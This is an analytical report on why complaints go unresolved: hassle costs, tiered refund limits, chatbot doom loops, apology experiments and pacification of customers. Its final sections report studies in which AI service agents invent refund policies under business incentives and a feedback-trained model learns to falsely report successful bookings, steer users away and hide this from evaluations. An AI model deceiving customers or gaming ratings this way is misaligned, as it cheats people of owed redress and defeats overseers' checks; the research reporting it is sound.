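Not all of the 42 abandoned their complaints. Some may have received a correct refusal, and some may still have been trying. The number of contacts people made is a better clue to who gave up. Complainants made 2.9 contacts on average, but 28% made only one, and 43% of those were satisfied with the result. The other 57%, about 16 of every 100 complainants, were less than satisfied and had not tried again by the time of the survey. Even this group is too broad a measure of abandonment, because CCMC counted people as satisfied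 only if they were completely satisfied or got more than they had asked for. The 16 would include someone who settled for a half-refund they found acceptable.

Persistence was not associated with more satisfaction, and only 24% of people who made six or more contacts were satisfied. The extra contacts may still have helped, since companies tend to settle easy cases at the first contact and leave the hard ones for later.

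CCMC's *2025 National Customer Rage Study* (2025) reports that 40% of complainants were satisfied, the highest level in the series. It also reports that 77% of customers had a problem in the past year and that 68% called complaining an effort, up from 65% in 2022. Complaint handling may have improved. But satisfaction among complainants would also rise, even if no company did better, if more people who were unlikely to be helped now gave up before complaining. The published summary doesn't give the share who never complained, which would help distinguish these explanations.

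According to AZ Big Media's *Customer rage hits record levels, ASU research shows*, a news report on the same survey of 1,000 Americans, 59% of customers with a problem said it had wasted their time. They lost an average of one full day, which is worth more to most people than a $40 late fee.

Customers who complain without success also seem to resent it more than they once did. Grainer and colleagues report that in 1976, customers who complained and were left dissatisfied were 9 percentage points more loyal to the brand than customers who had a problem and didn't complain. In surveys from 2003 to 2015, they were 11 points less loyal after minor problems and 6 points less after serious ones. By 2020 the gap was 22 points, according to CCMC. These surveys compare different people, and those who complained may have been angrier to begin with, so the figures don't show how much loyalty a failed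 complaint destroys. The interviews also changed from home visits to telephone calls and then to online panels.

### From chatbot to frustration to giving up

There is direct evidence that service bots fail people and that people get frustrated. Critics often say that these customers then give up, but this is mostly an inference.

Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) draws on the same 14-country survey. Nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service said it had brought them no benefit. The full report puts this 13 percentage points above the average for all uses of AI, which implies roughly 17% against 4%. Those other uses include looking things up and getting ideas, which don't involve asking a company for money. The report's comparison doesn't include human service, so it doesn't show that these customers would have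 done better with a human agent.

The CFPB's 2023 report on bank chatbots is the richest source on frustration, and it quotes complaints sent to the agency. One person had a credit card payment due that day and expected a late fee because the virtual assistant kept sending them in circles and they couldn't reach anyone to take the payment. Another spent two weeks trying to reach a live representative because a mortgage lender couldn't open their credit report, even though the company's system listed it as unfrozen. A third person, who was being pursued for a debt they said they didn't owe, tried both the online chat and the phone, but every option required them to log in to an account they didn't have.

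These accounts show in detail how doom loops trap people, but not how common the loops are. The CFPB estimates that more than 98 million people used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and it did not count the conversations that went well. The accounts also can't show that loops make people give up, because everyone quoted in the report went on to complain to a federal agency. A customer who paid the late fee and gave up would not appear in it.

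The CFPB also cites a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% needed a human afterwards. Someone who asks for a human is still pursuing the complaint, though some press coverage treats this as giving up. Parloa, a company that sells AI service agents, commissioned a poll of 1,001 American adults and reports that 55.5% will give an automated system less than three minutes before asking for a person (Parloa, 2026). *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the three minutes as the time people would wait "before walking away".

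The poll is weak evidence because Parloa profits if companies believe that their current systems drive customers away. Its questions also mix memories with predictions. When asked about the past, 53.6% said they had tried to force their way past a bot or phone menu, 43.9% of those by yelling "human" or "person", and 34.9% of all respondents said they had switched brands after bad service. Nearly one in three predicted that they would switch brands just to avoid being put on hold, but they may not follow through, because switching a service such as a bank takes effort. Parloa also concludes that seven in ten people would abandon an automated conversation after two failed exchanges, but it bases this on how often people said they would repeat themselves, not on observed behaviour.

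Gartner (2026) similarly found that only 27% of customers said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. This is also a stated intention, and it concerns chatbots rather than the complaint itself, which the customer may still pursue by phone.

The Taobao experiment recorded what customers did, and its results are some evidence against the idea that people who were not helped stop complaining. Frustrated customers whom the software handed to a human were more likely than comparable customers to come back about the same problem, which means they were still trying to solve it. But these customers did reach a person, so the result is little evidence about people who could not get past a bot. The hidden-button experiment could measure who stopped asking without getting a remedy if the company also checked every channel and its payment records.

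### Who gives up first

It seems plausible that older people, people with little free time and people using a second language give up sooner. The evidence for this is thin, and much of it concerns who complains at all rather than who gives up.

Larson and Batterson found that several American studies reported fewer complaints from people over 65, while others found no effect of age or more complaints from older customers. Older people may complain less because they buy less, so their rate per purchase could be normal. Of nine studies from other countries, six linked greater age with less complaining and one with more. Better-educated people complained more in seven of the nine, but American findings on education were mixed.

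The findings on race also conflict. One study in the review found lower complaint rates in areas with large minority populations, but another found that nonwhite Americans complained more about financial services. If complaint rates really are lower in some areas, a company that sends repair crews where complaints are most frequent will neglect those areas.

Larson and Batterson also ran online surveys of American adults in 2015 and 2022. About a third of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that they were likely to fill out a satisfaction survey after a bad shopping experience. Demographic traits did little to predict who agreed. People who tend to give socially approved answers were more likely to say they would complain, which is a reason to distrust surveys of what people intend to do.

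Differences between richer and poorer households can also start before anyone complains. Best and Andreasen ranked households by income, education and occupation. Not counting problems that were only about price, the lowest group reported problems with 15.8% of the kinds of purchase they had made, compared with 21.6% for the highest group. Best and Andreasen thought it unlikely that poorer households were buying better goods, and suggested that people who expect shoddy products may not see a defect as a problem, or may feel powerless to protest. Their survey didn't test either explanation.

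In the 2025 Rage Survey, complainants who called themselves upper class were nearly twice as satisfied with the result as everyone else. CCMC asks whether they argue better, persist longer or get better treatment because companies value their business, but doesn't answer. Of these explanations, only persistence would mean that poorer customers give up sooner.

The CFPB argues that bots which recognise only certain phrases are especially hard to use for people with limited English. This is plausible, since guessing the bank's wording is harder in a second language. The CFPB's report does not measure how many of these customers fail or give up.

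The claim that people with more free time persist longer is also an inference, based on the time waiting takes. A nurse on a twenty-minute break can't spend forty minutes in a chat, while a retired person perhaps can. By that reasoning, some older customers should persist longer than younger ones, even if they find the software harder to use. A company could test this by running the experiment with the hidden button and comparing how many people of each age, language and work schedule still got their money back.

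## When leaving complaints unresolved pays

A company saves money when a customer drops a valid claim. Queues, repeated questions and calls to a supervisor filter claims by the customer's patience and free time rather than by merit. Whether the company profits depends on how much future business it loses.

### What the company saves

Suppose a bank has wrongly charged 1,000 customers a $40 late fee, and handling each claim costs it $8. If claiming took no effort, all 1,000 would claim and the bank would spend $48,000. Now suppose the hassle cost of claiming ranges evenly from $0 to $80 across these customers, and the bank pays everyone who persists. Anyone whose hassle cost is above $40 gives up, which is half of them, and the bank saves

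500 × ($40 + $8) = $24,000

This is worth it to the bank only if it loses less than $48 in expected future profit for each person who gives up. If a typical customer would bring in another $500 of profit, the bank loses money once giving up raises their chance of leaving by more than 9.6 percentage points ($48 ÷ $500). For a customer worth $2,000, the threshold is 2.4 points.

The $48 break-even assumes that people give up before the bank spends anything on them and that the bank loses no future business from the 500 who persist. If the hassle costs it $16 of future business from each of them, the break-even falls to $32 for each person who gives up. The customers lose more than the bank saves. Those who give up lose a total of $20,000, and the others spend effort worth an average of $20 each, or $10,000 in total, to get their money.

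Hassle also deters people with false claims, but crudely. Suppose another 80 customers paid late and want the fee back anyway. If the bank's records expose three in four of them, a false claim is worth only $10 on average, so the hassle makes 70 of the 80 give up. It then stops 70 false claims and 500 valid ones. Checking the records without any hassle would have stopped 60 false claims and no valid ones.

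The saving disappears if claiming becomes easy. If an AI tool writes the customer's messages and waits for the replies, hassle costs might range only from $0 to $40, and nearly everyone would claim. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) examines this effect in public offices. It cites a 2026 study by Shah and Levy, which offers evidence suggesting that AI use is driving a "dramatic increase" in cases before US federal courts.

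### Why a company limits what the first agent can pay

Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, show how a company can build this filter into its staff hierarchy. They model a complaint as a game between a dissatisfied customer and the company's complaint department. The first agent she reaches can pay only up to a limit. She can accept that agent's offer or spend more time and effort escalating to a manager who can pay more. Her choice is like that of a shopper who can buy at the price in front of her or go to another shop in the hope of a better one.

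A simplified example shows why limiting what the first agent can pay can raise profit. The bank owes each customer $40, and a manager always pays in full. The hassle cost of reaching the manager is spread evenly across customers from $0 to $30. If the first agent can pay only $25, escalating is worth another $15, so the half of customers whose hassle cost is below $15 escalate and the other half settle for $25.

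| First agent's limit | Gain from escalating | Share who escalate | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $0 | 0% | $40.00 |
| $35 | $5 | 17% | $35.83 |
| $25 | $15 | 50% | $32.50 |
| $15 | $25 | 83% | $35.83 |
| $0 | $40 | 100% | $40.00 |

If the first agent holds back only $5, few people bother to argue, but the bank saves little on each of them. If the agent can't pay anything, everyone has a reason to ask for the manager. The bank pays least with a limit of $25, and it never refuses a customer who escalates. In an earlier version of the model, which Dukes presented at a seminar (*Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management*, 2016), the company also looks for the structure that minimises payouts while still honouring legitimate complaints.

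According to the 2016 version, tiers pay only when customers' hassle costs are high enough. If reaching the manager cost customers between $0 and $6 in the example above, the best limit would save the bank only $1.50 per claim, and a second layer of staff could easily use up that saving. The paper also recommends giving junior agents more authority when the company sells more expensive products. This holds in the example because the effort of reaching a manager doesn't grow with the refund. If the bank owed $400 and hassle costs still ranged from $0 to $30, the best limit would be $385.

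In Dukes's model, larger hassle costs raise prices as well as profits, so customers don't get lower prices in return for worse service.

Dukes and Zhu (2020) conclude in *Why Bad Customer Service Won't Improve Anytime Soon* that companies are also more likely to use tiers in markets with little competition. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an essay about the same research, gives the example of United Airlines, which stayed highly profitable and had no noticeable loss of market share after a widely shared 2017 video showed a bumped passenger being dragged off one of its planes. Frustrating customers is riskier where they can leave more easily. *Customer Frustration by Design?*, a summary of the research by the Marketing Science Institute, warns that the practice can damage a company's reputation and eventually its profits.

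The essay draws on interviews with call-centre managers and a study of more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel. Most of the companies had at least two levels of agents. At an Indian call centre that served a seller of language-learning products, first-level agents could replace items but not give refunds. They told anyone who insisted on a refund to call the US headquarters during business hours.

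These examples fit the model, but they don't show that companies created tiers to wear customers down. In the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020), Zhu said that he and Dukes had relied on anecdotes and published reports rather than measuring service across industries. A company might also bar an outside call centre from giving refunds because it fears fraud or mistakes there. The model shows that tiers can be profitable even if a simpler system would cost no more to run. Finding out how often companies adopt tiers to wear customers down would require internal records or comparisons between companies.

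The essay also suggests that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs and so receive smaller payouts on average. The evidence on who gives up sooner is thin, but in the model, higher hassle costs would lead to smaller payouts. If the hassle cost of reaching the manager ranged from $0 to $30 for one group of customers and from $0 to $60 for another, then under the $25 limit the first group would receive $32.50 on average and the second $28.75 for the same claim.

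### A model in which nobody gives up

Companies also have tiers because experts cost more than junior staff and chatbots. In *Customer Service Operations*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026) model a system in which a "gatekeeper", either a human agent or a chatbot, takes each request and passes those it can't solve to an expert. The framework draws on interviews with BlackBeltHelp, which provides support services for higher education.

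A human gatekeeper works through a list of possible solutions, each with a known duration and chance of success. After each failure, the gatekeeper can try the next solution or transfer the customer to an expert. In a "warm" transfer, the gatekeeper introduces the customer to the expert and explains the problem. In a "cold" transfer, the gatekeeper just puts the customer in the expert's queue, which frees the gatekeeper sooner but takes more of the expert's time. The best choice depends on whether another customer has arrived and whether an expert is free. The chatbot can only try everything its developers trained it to do and then make a cold transfer.

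The company also decides how many agents to employ and how much to spend on training the bot. Customers choose the human, the bot or neither based on the waits and transfers they expect. In one numerical example, the best design without a chatbot has three agents who transfer every customer after one failed attempt, and earns 1.70 units of profit per period. Adding a bot that solves about 30% of requests raises profit to 2.40. If the agents use the saved time to stay with each customer until they solve the problem, profit reaches 2.70. The best design with the bot cuts the agents to two and earns 2.82. A chatbot can therefore improve human service as well as save money, although these figures come from assumed costs rather than an observed company.

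This result depends on Dada and colleagues' assumption that the company earns nothing from customers who go without help, and so never gains from an unsolved problem. In their model, a customer who enters the system stays until someone solves her problem, which the expert can always do. The company earns its revenue (20 units in the example) only when the problem is solved. Customers go without help only if they choose not to make contact, or if they find the agent busy and don't turn to the bot.

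That is a reasonable assumption for a company that gets paid for each problem it solves. It doesn't fit the late fee, where solving the problem costs the bank $48 and giving up costs it only whatever future business it loses:

| | Company paid to solve problems | Bank that owes a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | Gains revenue, minus the cost of service | Loses $48 |
| Customer gives up | Gains nothing | Loses expected future business |

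A bank could use the gatekeeper framework to plan its staffing for forgotten passwords. To use the framework for refunds, the bank would have to add the payouts and the customers who give up. Otherwise, the framework would leave out both the money that poor service saves and the harm it does.

### The case for inviting complaints

The opposing view is that companies should make complaining easy and settle generously. *A Model for Customer Complaint Management* (Fornell and Wernerfelt, 1988) treats complaint handling as defensive marketing, which means keeping existing customers rather than winning new ones. It analyses how much compensation and effort is best for a monopoly and for companies with competitors, and compares this spending with offensive marketing such as advertising. A company can gain by encouraging dissatisfied customers to complain, because a complaint gives it a chance to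 keep a customer who might otherwise leave silently.

For example, suppose a bank spends $150 on advertising to attract each new customer and $48 to settle a complaint about a late fee. If half of the settlements keep a customer who would otherwise have left, the bank pays $96 for each customer it keeps. Settling is cheaper than advertising as long as more than 32% of settlements keep such a customer ($48 ÷ $150).

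Fornell and Wernerfelt also derive a formula for the market share that a company gains by managing complaints. The basic idea is easiest to see with two banks, A and B, when everyone who leaves one joins the other. In the long run,

A's market share = B's leaving rate ÷ (A's leaving rate + B's leaving rate)

If two banks, A and B, each lose 10% of their customers to the other every year, each ends up with half the market. If A halves its rate to 5% by settling complaints, its share rises to 67%. If B then does the same, they return to 50% each and both pay for more settlements. Competition can keep both banks settling complaints even though neither gains market share in the end, because a bank that doesn't settle while its rival does loses customers, whereas a monopoly has no rival to lose them to.

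Hassle may also harm a company more than its role as a filter suggests, because people who give up on a complaint may still act on it. Blodgett, Wakefield and Barnes (1995, *The effects of customer service on consumer complaining behavior*) found that customers' perceived chance of success was the main factor in whether they sought redress or left and criticised the seller to others. Bolfing (1989, *How do Customers Express Dissatisfaction*) likewise found that barriers in the complaint process pushed customers towards harmful word of mouth. Hassle lowers customers' perceived chance of success, so the same obstacles that save a company refunds can also drive customers away and lead them to criticise it to others.

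Both studies predate online reviews, which let one angry customer reach thousands of buyers. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) reports interviews with merchants who pay even doubtful claims because reviews matter so much to them. One clothing seller said a bad review cost more than the profit from several sales. These merchants are well past their equivalent of the $48 break-even.

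But easy refunds can also burden merchants. Of 17 participants on the merchants' side, 12 said that gathering evidence against a claim took them far more effort than it took the customer to request a refund. A fruit seller who earned about one yuan (roughly 14 US cents) per order found it too expensive to report a dishonest customer. A cheap way to check claims would help such sellers more than making refunds harder to request or granting them automatically.

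Companies therefore have the most reason to invite complaints when customers can easily leave, reviews influence other buyers and the company can verify claims cheaply. The late fee complaint meets the last condition, since the bank can look up the payment date. But changing banks takes effort, so the bank may have less reason to worry about losing the customer than a clothing seller would.

### When helping people raises the complaint count

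A company that settles complaints well may receive more of them. *The Squeaky Wheel Gets the Grease* (Ma, Sun and Kekre, 2015) examined this on Twitter, modelling how customers' feelings towards a company changed over time and other reasons for complaining, such as the hope of redress. According to *Beware of Twitter's Squeaky Wheel Trap*, a summary from the Robert H. Smith School of Business at Ma's university, helping customers improved their relationship with the company. It also made them more likely to complain in future than people who felt the same about the company but had not complained. The net effect of helping was still positive.

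Sun, Gao and Rui (2021), in *Does Active Service Intervention Drive More Complaints on Social Media?*, also found that helping customers caused more complaints. They attribute the increase to other customers seeing the company respond and learning that they can get help there, so the extra complaints don't mean that companies are training people to complain about nothing.

This matters for any system scored on the number of complaints, because

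complaints received = people with a problem × share of them who complain

Suppose a bank wrongly charges 1,000 customers each month. In January, 200 of them complain on social media and the bank refunds them all. Other customers notice, so 300 complain in February, and the bank refunds them too. Complaints have risen by 50%, while the number of customers left without a refund has fallen from 800 to 700. In March the bank starts ignoring complaints, and by April only 100 customers complain. That is a third of February's total, but none of the 1,000 customers charged that month gets a refund.

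A manager judged only on the number of complaints would look worst in February and best in April. The experience of Ma and his co-authors suggests that also tracking whether customers' attitudes improve would partly correct this. For the late fee, the bank can count how many wrong charges it has repaid.

### Design, neglect and drift

A customer stuck in a doom loop can't tell whether the company meant to trap her. Managers may have designed the obstacles to pay fewer refunds. They may have neglected the system by cutting staff or ignoring broken menus. Or service may have drifted because managers set a target, such as a higher containment rate, and staff or software met it by making people give up.

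Researchers often call such obstacles sludge, meaning friction that makes it needlessly hard for people to get what they want or are entitled to. For example, a company might accept refund forms only by post. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* notes that research on the burdens citizens face uses overlapping terms, including "sludge", "red tape" and "ordeals". Sludge can be unintentional, so finding it doesn't explain why it is there.

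Companies can keep neglecting complaints even when better service would be profitable and nobody is trying to save money on refunds. In a 1981 article, Fornell cited research showing that most consumer affairs departments worked in isolation and had little influence over product quality, pricing or advertising. In *The Vicious Circle of Consumer Complaints* (1984), Fornell and Westbrook describe how a company with many complaints comes to listen to them less. Its managers grow tired of the department that brings bad news and leave it out of decisions, so the faults remain and produce more complaints.

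Several kinds of evidence could help tell the explanations apart.

| Evidence | Design | Neglect | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Estimates of refunds avoided | Unanswered requests for staff or repairs | Containment targets that don't mention refunds |
| Timing | Service worsens when refunds become more expensive | Service worsens after budget cuts | Service worsens after a new target or bonus |
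| Two equally difficult requests, one of which requires a payout | The one with the payout takes longer | Both take about as long | Both take about as long if the target treats them alike |
| Managers' response to proof of unpaid refunds | They keep the obstacles | They fix the obstacles if someone presses them | They change the target |

No single row is conclusive. A payout may take longer because staff are checking for fraud. Managers who adopted a target innocently may also keep it after learning what it does, which makes an unintended effect deliberate.

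Some of this evidence is easier to find for AI agents, because engineers write down what they want the system to do. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained an agent to handle disputes over late, damaged or missing food. The agent earned points for satisfying simulated customers and following rules of good service. It lost points for issuing vouchers, and the penalty increased when the voucher rate exceeded a target of 30% of conversations. A small model issued vouchers in 38.8% of conversations without any penalty and in 30.8% with the adjustable penalty.

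This is a deliberate cost limit, and the paper discloses it. The limit covers all conversations together and doesn't depend on how many customers deserve compensation. If restaurants spoiled more orders, the same target would push the agent to leave more of those customers without a voucher. But a voucher may be a goodwill gesture, so the experiment doesn't show that Meituan withholds compensation it owes.

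*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closer to separating the company's instructions from the agent's own response to pressure. Its researchers tested 18 AI models as service agents in eight areas, including refunds, billing disputes and insurance claims. They first asked each model a neutral question to check that it could identify what the company owed the customer. They then had it talk with a simulated customer under one of three private instructions. The first was to follow company policy accurately, the second gave a business reason to withhold the remedy, and the third was to lie.

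With the neutral instruction, no model with reported results made false claims in more than 2.1% of the conversations where the customer was owed something. The average across all models was about 24% with the business incentive and about 69% with the order to lie. With the incentive alone, GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half of conversations. Outside debt collection, most lies involved an invented policy, such as a rule that refunds could only be store credit.

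An invented policy in a chat log therefore doesn't show whether a manager told the agent to lie or the agent drifted into lying. In the refund cases, the agent had an incentive to avoid a cash refund "by any means available", so the company had chosen the outcome, though not necessarily the lie. A containment target is milder pressure because it isn't tied to refunds, and the researchers didn't test one.

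Researchers tested whether training could make a model lie more by rewarding a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for reaching the outcome the company preferred. Its rate of lying under the incentive went from 51% to 52%, which is well within the margin of error. Rewarding it for giving customers what they were owed cut the rate to 40%. The training was brief and the model was small and old, so this is only weak evidence against a drift towards lying. A more direct test would train two copies of a current agent on the same complaints, one to keep customers away from staff and the other to get valid refunds paid. It would then compare how many customers each copy left without the money they were owed.

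## Calming a complainant without putting the matter right

Hassle makes customers drop complaints while they are still annoyed. A company can also keep money it owes customers by making them feel better about not getting it. This counts as pacification only if something the company does leaves the complainant less angry or less inclined to complain, and the company still owes redress when it closes the case.

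Pacification means calming a complainant without putting the matter right, whatever the company's motives. An agent who believes that a refund is on its way has still pacified the customer if the money never arrives. An agent who soothes a shouting customer, finds out when she paid and then returns her $40 has not pacified her, because the complaint was put right.

Someone who abandons a complaint still feels wronged, and she may tell her friends about the bank or try again when she has more time. A customer who has been calmed sees less reason to do either.

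An honest explanation of a justified refusal can also calm a customer, for example if a bot shows him that he paid two days late and he accepts that the bank was right. This isn't pacification, because the bank owes him nothing.

Sometimes an apology is part of the redress. Suppose a bank employee publicly accuses our customer, in front of a queue of people, of lying about her payment. She now has two complaints, one about the fee and one about the insult. A proper apology can put the insult right. If it also makes her stop asking for the $40, the bank has pacified her about the fee.

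### Three borderline cases

Suppose a bank owes a customer a refund of a $40 late fee. The branch manager is truly sorry and says so, but doesn't refund it. If the customer goes home calmer, the manager has only pacified her, because his sincerity doesn't return her money. If she knew that the bank owed her the $40 and that she could have it by asking, but told the manager to keep it, she would have forgiven the debt and no wrong would remain. The bank can't infer from her silence that she has forgiven it.

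A $15 voucher is redress for at most $15 of the $40, and for less if using it means buying something she doesn't want. If the voucher makes her feel that the matter is closed, the bank has pacified her about the other $25. If she is still annoyed and takes it only because she can't face another phone call, she has abandoned the $25.

The hardest case to detect is one in which a bank's bot persuades a customer to drop a valid claim by citing a rule that doesn't exist. She believes the bot, thanks it and gives it five stars. Even if a researcher called her two weeks later, she would say the bank had treated her well, so the error could be found only by checking the payment record.

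### An apology against five euros

*The Power of Apology* (Abeler, Calaki and colleagues, 2009) compared apologies with money as a way of getting complaints withdrawn. The study worked with a company that made more than 10,000 sales a month on the German eBay site. At the time, a buyer and seller could agree to cancel a rating the buyer had left. About 99% of ratings on eBay were positive, and a seller whose share fell below 98% lost an official certificate, so the company was eager to have neutral and negative ratings cancelled.

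All 632 customers who left a neutral or negative rating between November 2007 and April 2008 took part without knowing it. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to one of three emails. One apologised, gave a reason for the bad service (for example, that the manufacturer had delivered the wrong goods) without admitting fault, and asked the customer to withdraw the rating. The other two didn't apologise, but offered €2.50 or €5 for withdrawing the rating. The average purchase had cost €23.20.

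| Email | Share of customers who withdrew the rating |
|---|---|
| Apology with a reason | 44.8% |
| Offer of €2.50 | 19.3% |
| Offer of €5 | 22.9% |

For every 100 customers, the apology removed about 45 bad ratings and cost nothing in compensation. The €5 offer removed about 23 and cost about €115. Customers who had paid more for their goods were less likely to accept the money, but the price made no clear difference to how customers responded to the apology.

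No group in the experiment received a plain request to withdraw the rating, so the results don't show how many customers would have agreed without an apology or money. The apology was also the only email that explained what had gone wrong, so the explanation may account for part of the apology's effect.

It is also unclear how many of these customers the company pacified without putting the matter right, because the paper doesn't report how many still had a valid claim. Some had received damaged goods or goods of lower quality than advertised, but others had already been refunded for items that never came. In every case, withdrawing the rating removed a complaint that other buyers relied on, even though the original service had been just as bad. eBay later abolished this kind of withdrawal.

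### Apologies to late Uber riders

*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger experiment, in which money worked better than words. It covered 1.5 million Uber riders in six large US markets in 2017. Three of the four authors worked at Uber during the research. Riders entered the experiment when a trip was among the latest 5% in their city compared with the app's original estimate, which generally meant at least 10 to 15 minutes late.

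The researchers divided riders into eight groups by combining four kinds of message with either a $5 coupon or no coupon. One kind contained no apology. A basic apology acknowledged that the trip had taken longer than estimated, another apology accepted blame for the bad estimate, and a third promised that Uber was working to do better. Emails went out an hour after the trip, and the researchers tracked each rider's spending for 84 days, subtracting the value of any coupons.

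In the first week, the coupon alone raised spending by about 1.5%, and adding the basic apology made no difference. Without a coupon, none of the three apologies had a statistically significant effect. When the researchers combined the apologies without coupons, they found that these had reduced spending by day 84, with estimates ranging from 0.6% to 1.4%. An earlier analysis had found that very late trips cut riders' later spending by 5% to 10%, so even the coupon recovered only a small part of the loss.

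When riders had a second or third late trip, the researchers randomly chose which of them would get another apology. A second apology had no clear effect. After a third late trip, riders who got a third apology with a coupon spent less over the next week than riders who had received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues suggest that customers hear an apology as a promise to do better, so each further failure breaks that promise.

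The theory behind the experiment treats an apology as evidence about what kind of company the customer is dealing with. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief,

new odds that the company is careful = old odds × (how often careful companies apologise ÷ how often careless ones do)

If all companies send an automatic apology after every mistake, the customer learns nothing from it about whether a company is careful. Suppose instead that careful companies pay the customer $5 after 80% of their mistakes, and careless ones do so after 40% because they expect to lose the customer anyway. A payment then doubles the odds that the company is careful, so a customer who thought the chance was 50% now thinks it is 67%.

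On this theory, a chatbot's apology should have little effect, since it costs the company almost nothing. The Uber results fit, and so does a separate experiment at Via, another ride company, where Halperin and colleagues found that a $5 coupon after a bad ride raised spending, while an apology alone had no significant effect. But the eBay seller's apology was also free, and it worked far better than money.

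### Why words worked on eBay and not at Uber

Halperin and colleagues suggest that the two experiments may have had different results because they measured different things. An eBay customer could withdraw a rating with a few clicks and lose nothing, whereas Uber benefited only if riders kept spending money. Halperin and colleagues also point out that the eBay seller offered money in exchange for a better record, which customers may have seen as a bribe, while Uber gave its coupon with no conditions. They describe both explanations as speculation.

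The customers' situations also differed. Everyone in the eBay experiment had left a bad rating, and the apology addressed the reason they gave. Uber sent standard emails to riders who had been late, whether or not they had complained. Only about 30% of recipients opened them, so many never read the apology. The coupon had an advantage because the subject line mentioned it.

A manager judged on the number of bad ratings would choose the apology, while one judged on customers' spending over the next three months would choose the coupon. Neither experiment compared these options with full redress, such as refunding the price of damaged goods.

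### Angry customers and human-like chatbots

Companies often give chatbots names and faces so that customers will like them. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) found that this tends to backfire with customers who are already angry.

Researchers first analysed 461,689 chats with a mobile phone company's bot from 2016 and 2017. The bot had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page listing her likes and dislikes. The researchers counted how often customers used the bot's name, as a sign that they were treating it like a person. Using the name was more strongly associated with a low rating when the customer's language was angrier. This is weak evidence, because customers rated only 7.5% of the chats and an angry person may use a name sarcastically.

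The experiments that followed are more convincing. In one, 197 people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken shortly before a trip. The researchers added delays and useless phone calls to half the participants' stories to make them angry. Everyone then chatted with either an "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", a bot that had a face and called itself "I". Both chats ended with a promise that a representative would be in touch. Angry participants gave the plain bot 2.58 stars out of five and Jamie 2.09. Among the others, the difference was not significant. In a similar experiment, sad participants rated Jamie higher, at 2.53 stars against 1.90 for the plain bot.

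Another experiment, with 365 people who had read an angry scenario, varied whether the bot solved the problem. When the bot left matters unclear, people rated the company 4.28 out of 7 if it had a name and a face and 5.06 if it had neither. When the bot answered the question and confirmed that the camera would arrive in time, the name and face made no significant difference. The difference between these two effects fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

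Crolic and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is that people expect more from a bot that seems human, and angry people are quicker to punish it when it falls short. A friendly persona may therefore be a poor way to calm angry customers. However, the experiments tested names, pictures and the word "I" rather than expressions of sympathy, and the bots followed fixed scripts. A current AI agent can respond to the details of a complaint, so it may be much better at calming people.

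### Softening the caller's voice

Software can also make a customer sound calmer without calming them. The Japanese telecoms company SoftBank described an "Emotion Canceling" project in June 2024 (SoftBank, 2024) and launched the product, SoftVoice, in February 2026 (SoftBank, 2026). SoftVoice adjusts the pitch and intensity of an angry caller's voice in real time, so the employee hears the same words in a gentler tone. In SoftBank's own tests, this reduced a measure of perceived anger by more than 30% and had no measurable negative effect on call quality or handling time.

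SoftVoice weakens a complaint signal without pacifying the caller. The caller is as angry as before, but an employee can no longer judge from the caller's voice how serious the problem is. SoftVoice can also play automatic warnings during abusive or very long calls. A customer who stays on the line because nobody has returned her $40 could conceivably trigger one.

There is still a good case for the software, because abuse from customers is a serious problem for call-centre staff. Japan's labour ministry set October 2026 as the date from which companies must protect employees from it. Softer voices might also help callers get redress. In the Taobao experiment, workers offered fewer solutions when they took over chats with frustrated customers, so workers who feel less under attack might offer more. SoftBank didn't report in its announcement whether callers' problems were solved more often.

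### What an agent learns from approval

A company might train its AI agent on customers' ratings without ever intending to pacify anyone. Whether the agent would learn to do so depends on what else the company rewards. Suppose an agent can respond to a valid $40 claim in three ways, and customers rate it at the end of the chat:

| Reply | Positive ratings | Score on ratings alone | Score minus one point per dollar paid |
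|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the $40 | 90% | 90 | 50 |
| Admits that it won't refund the $40 | 30% | 30 | 30 |
| Falsely promises that the refund is coming | 70% | 70 | 70 |

An agent scored only on customer ratings scores highest by paying complainants, and it might well pay people with no valid claim too. If payouts lower its score, it scores highest by falsely promising to pay. The same is true if it has no power to pay, because its only alternative is to admit that it can't. Meituan's delivery agent had a score of this general kind, earning points for satisfied customers and losing them for issuing vouchers, but that doesn't show that it learned to pacify anyone.

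Collecting ratings later would help. If customers rated the agent after their next statement arrived, the false promise might get only 5% and the refund would score higher again. The delay wouldn't help if the agent had convinced a customer that she owed the fee.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a language model can learn this kind of behaviour. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, talk to simulated users who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process with more users until the ratings stopped improving.

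In one set of conversations, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error. During training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the user might not want the trip, for instance because of bad weather. A bank's agent could respond in similar ways when a refund fails.

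The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model being trained stopped lying about successful bookings but began steering users away from booking, which is harder to spot. In complaint handling, the equivalent would be an agent that no longer invents refunds but persuades customers that they don't want one.

Averages can hide such behaviour. In another set of conversations, users asked for support with personal problems, and some rewarded the model for encouraging harmful choices. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after training.

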